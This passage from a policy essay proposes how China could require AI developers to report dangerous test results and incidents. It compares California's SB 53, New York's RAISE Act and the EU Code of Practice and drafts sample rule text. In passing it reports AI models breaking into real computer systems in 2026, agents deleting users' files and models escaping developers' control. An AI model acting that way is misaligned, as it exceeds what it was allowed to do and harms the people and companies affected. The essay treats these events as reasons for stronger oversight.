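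The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025; safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues) is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026.

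| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | The four listed above | The same four | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reason to believe it happened | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, from learning of the model's involvement |
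| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Other reports that can reveal early signs | Risk summaries at release, and every three months for internal use | The same | Full safety report by release, with updates |
| Staff protection | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | None in the Act | No retaliation against anyone who reports a systemic risk on reasonable grounds |

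None of these rules requires a developer to promptly report a result like the one in the hypothetical pathogen test. Under the California and New York rules, the result does not count as an incident. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, but it can delay the summary by delaying the release. The quarterly reports on internal use go to the state confidentially and can reveal a danger before release, but they cover risks from the company's own use of a model.

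The EU Code goes furthest. By the time of release, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes all test results relevant to the model's severe risks and explains why those risks are acceptable. If a near miss or a new ability seriously undermines that explanation, the developer must update the report "within a reasonable amount of time" and share it within five business days of approving the update. So the AI Office learns of dangers that haven't harmed anyone, though the developer has some freedom over the timing.

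The break-ins of 2026 showed the limits of California's triggers. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's incident (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrower approach a mistake. The EU Code fits such a case better because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly covers cyberattacks, although a developer could still argue that a small intrusion is not serious. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules the following month (CalMatters 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

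### The trigger

A Chinese AI rule could keep Article 60's principle of reporting signs of an emergency early. But it could not rely on the grade of a future emergency, as Article 62 does, or on the emergency happening inside the organisation, as Article 35 does. A safety team can measure what a model does in a test much more easily than it can predict how many people someone outside the organisation might hurt with it.

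*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help people without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws. If someone without that training then does so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it within 24 hours, even if it caused no damage. Ortega bases the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also cover near misses.

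This trigger is valuable because the developer decides what would count as bad news before it has any to hide. It also covers dangers that regulators have not thought of, as long as the safety case rules them out. But a developer could write a vague safety case with few claims that evidence could weaken, so a regulator would have to list the claims that every safety case must include. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released systems. To catch the pathogen result, China would have to require a safety case before a developer tests a model or lets its staff use it widely.

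A short list of specific dangers would make the trigger easier to apply. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes escalating some incidents before anyone confirms harm, including when a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when someone steals model weights, and when the developer loses control of a model. The developer is often the first to see these dangers but is unlikely to see the damage that follows elsewhere. The paper also recommends rules for grouping related incidents, which would help when an agent deletes a few files from each of several hundred users.

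A list combined with a safety case would avoid some of the trouble that China had with unexplained pneumonia, where doctors had only a broad definition that many did not understand. The rule could say:

> A developer must report any test result or event, before or after a model's release, that gives it reason to believe the model could help cause mass casualties or a serious cyberattack, has escaped the developer's control, or is materially more dangerous than the developer claimed in its safety case.

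Such a duty could discourage testing, since a developer that never looks for a danger has nothing to report. China would therefore need to require the tests as well. Zhang and colleagues propose that regators register a model only if its developer has tested it for catastrophic risks and has a policy specifying which results would require stronger safeguards. They note that Chinese standard-setters have already considered such risks. A February 2024 draft of China's safety requirements for generative AI told developers to pay attention to models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. But registration comes shortly before public release, so some tests would have to happen earlier.

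Regulators should also check which Chinese models the American computing threshold would cover before adopting it. SB 53 states that smaller models may become dangerous and requires a yearly review of its definitions.

### The recipient

The 2025 public health law, under which doctors report online, is a better precedent here than the general law, which routes reports through local government. An AI rule could go further and have developers report directly to a national office, with a copy to the province in case it needs to involve local police or hospitals.

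Zhang and colleagues recommend that frontier developers and the authorities set up dedicated channels between them before an emergency. The CAC is an obvious host, but its power over product launches gives companies a reason not to report incidents. CNCERT might be a better first recipient because it has technical staff and already receives incident reports, though it belongs to the same system and could not be fully independent.

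Such an office could borrow two requirements from New York's law. Large developers must give New York's office the names of a main contact and two substitutes, so officials know whom to call, and must share the cost of running it. A similar charge in China could pay for biologists and security engineers whom a district government could not afford.

> The developer must send its report directly to the national AI incident office, which immediately sends copies to the province and the ministries concerned. Nobody else may delay or edit the report.

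### The deadline

"Immediately" is a reasonable standard when a model is attacking a hospital, but it is too vague for a test result that scientists need time to interpret. A fixed deadline has to start at the right moment. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, while New York requires one when there is a reasonable belief that it has.

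When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose a rule covered test results, and a team got a worrying result on 1 March and spent three weeks repeating the test to confirm it. A 15-day deadline that started at confirmation would expire on 6 April. A 72-hour deadline that started at reasonable suspicion would expire on 4 March, and the team could send the results of the repeated tests later.

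The CAC's rules for cybersecurity incidents allow incomplete first reports. The EU Code does too, and it requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. An AI rule could keep this approach but allow more than the CAC's four hours for the first report when no damage is occurring, because a rushed team might report the result of a faulty test as an incident.

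> The developer must send a first report within 24 hours if the danger is continuing, and otherwise within 72 hours of having reason to suspect it. The developer must then add missing facts as it learns them.

### Penalties for silence

The ban on obstructing other people's reports, or telling them to delay, falsify or conceal one, could carry over almost unchanged, since a chief executive can silence a safety team as easily as a mayor can silence county officials. The condition that concealment is punished only if it has consequences would have to change, because it makes the penalty deter least when a danger looks unlikely.

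California and New York can fine a large developer that fails to report an incident, and they don't have to show that the failure caused harm. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The California Legislature cut its maximum from $10 million while amending the bill. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, probably far less than it would lose by delaying an important launch. A Chinese fine would deter more if it rose with revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but neither state's fine applies to them.

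Even a large fine does little to deter concealment if nobody can discover it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for relying on the press, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions, with no systematic way to verify compliance. AI tests usually leave records, which helps inspectors. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old test records. If developers had to keep these records for several years, as signatories of the EU Code must keep their incident records, inspectors could compare a sample with the reports they had received.

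> Anyone who knowingly hides a reportable danger, or tells someone else to delay, change or withhold a report, is liable whether or not harm follows.

A developer that reports late but voluntarily should still pay much less than one that inspectors catch, or it would have no reason to come forward after missing the deadline.

### Protection for honest reports

An AI rule could include the 2025 public health law's protection for honest mistakes. AI developers would need this protection at least as much as doctors do, because experts disagree about what many AI test results mean.

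They also need protection when the report is correct. The developer of a model that broke into another company may have to describe its own negligence. Under the EU Code, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the authorities would have to prove the fault separately. That wording does not excuse the negligence, and it should not, because a company could then escape liability for a break-in by reporting it.

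Zhang and colleagues also recommend reviews without blame, in which investigators look for the causes of a failure without trying to punish anyone. Technology companies often use them because people disclose more when they are not defending themselves. This would be a large change in China, where the investigations of the recent mine accidents ended with long lists of people to discipline. American aviation offers one way to reconcile learning from failures with discipline. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the rules. China could likewise give technical reviews to a body with no power to punish and leave deliberate concealment to the disciplinary authorities.

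> Nobody is liable for an honest report that proves mistaken, and the authorities may not treat a report as an admission of fault.

### Protection for staff

Article 9's promise of confidentiality is worth keeping, but an AI rule would have to extend it to employees who report a danger without accusing anyone, and ban employers from retaliating. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and safeguards for AI developers' employees.

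SB 53 has strong remedies for the people it covers. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or certain colleagues. In court, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. China's Work Safety Law leaves that burden on the employee.

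SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who came across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, which looks especially unwise after 2026, when an outside company, Irregular, ran some of the tests in which models broke into real systems.

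The EU Code covers anyone who learned of the risk through work for the developer, and it counts bad appraisals and a hostile workplace as retaliation. However, it lists the absence of retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, so it is weaker than a direct ban. EU whistleblower law applies separately, and the Commission has opened its own channel for AI whistleblowers, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. A Chinese rule could combine the Code's wide coverage with California's burden of proof:

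> No company may punish or disadvantage an employee or contractor for reporting a danger on reasonable grounds. If the company acts against that person afterwards, it must prove that it had another reason.

Rewards matter less here than in mines and factories, because AI engineers are well paid.

### Feedback

An AI rule should add a deadline to Article 9's right to hear the result. Under SB 53, a large developer must let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company and must update them every month on its investigation. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to reply or act. New York's office has the same limited duty.

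Other developers need feedback too, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. California and New York will publish anonymised summaries of incidents only once a year, beginning in 2027 and 2028. That is much too slow when several companies may be repeating the same configuration mistake.

The national office must confirm receipt within one day, tell the reporter within 30 days what it found and did, and promptly warn other developers that may have the same problem.

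### A channel between China and the United States

A danger may also affect another country, for example if someone steals a model or an agent attacks computers abroad. Karson and Koh propose a channel for urgent AI incidents that would be voluntary, limited to technical facts and run by civilian agencies. The State Department and its technical partner, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could run the US side, and the foreign ministry and the CAC could run the Chinese side. Existing hotlines are poorly suited to this. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the new channel working.

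Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, so a model that is out of control could qualify before it hurts anyone, though a test result from a sealed laboratory probably would not. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* sets the trigger later, at death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or more than an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure. Governments would report voluntarily within 48 hours. Beijing could use this channel to share a warning it already had, but the channel would not help it get one from a developer.

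### Objections to central reporting

Trivial reports could overwhelm a national office, as reports of unexplained pneumonia nearly overwhelmed China's health authorities in 2013. This is less likely for AI. If each of the 22 companies that have signed China's safety commitments sent two reports a week, the office would receive about 2,300 a year, or roughly two a week for each member of a staff of twenty. The risk is greater if the trigger for reporting is too loose. Users constantly find small ways around a chatbot's safeguards, and under Ortega's wording each could trigger a report by weakening a claim in the safety case. Requiring a material increase in danger would exclude most of these, and developers could report the rest together every month.

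Developers also worry about trade secrets. SB 53 lets only officials who need internal-use reports see them, and both states exempt these and incident reports from public records requests. Such rules may reassure a Chinese company less. Zhang and colleagues cite research that describes the Chinese government as an investor, supplier and customer as well as a regulator, so a report could reach officials who have a stake in a competitor. Fewer people would see the report if it went straight to one national office instead of through a district and a city, and the first report need not include model weights, source code or the details of a pathogen plan. Some risk of leaks would remain, as it does with the security flaws that companies must already report.

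The objection that the state could use these reports for its own purposes is harder to answer. Chinese AI rules have concentrated on controlling content, and an office that can demand reports about dangerous models could start demanding them about politically awkward ones. A narrow list of triggers and a ban on using the reports for other purposes would help, but the authorities would have to enforce these limits on themselves. A government could also learn that a model is good at cyberattacks and decide to use it instead of making it safer. American law does not remove this danger either, because both state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. Karson and Koh try to limit the danger between countries by confining their channel to technical facts about shared risks, which would exclude deliberate state attacks. Within China, the objection is a good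 reason to keep the duty narrow but a weaker reason to have none, because the government can already demand a great deal from developers, and without a clear rule it may still not ask about the dangers that matter most.

Finally, the national authorities might receive a warning and do nothing. This is a serious objection because they delayed warning the public about COVID-19. Ortega would give a government agency power to coordinate containment, investigate the model and require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. China could also require the authorities to record their decision and their reasons within a few days, and to send a copy to a second ministry so that one office could not suppress the report. These steps would make inaction easier to trace, but they could not force political leaders to act.

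Developers can reduce their dependence on officials by deciding in advance what they will do. Under the policies that Zhang and colleagues recommend, a developer that got a dangerous test result would have to strengthen its safeguards or halt the release, even if the government had not yet responded. But companies can abandon such promises when competition increases. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They therefore want binding rules to require these policies, so that a company could not drop its safeguards while it waited for Beijing.
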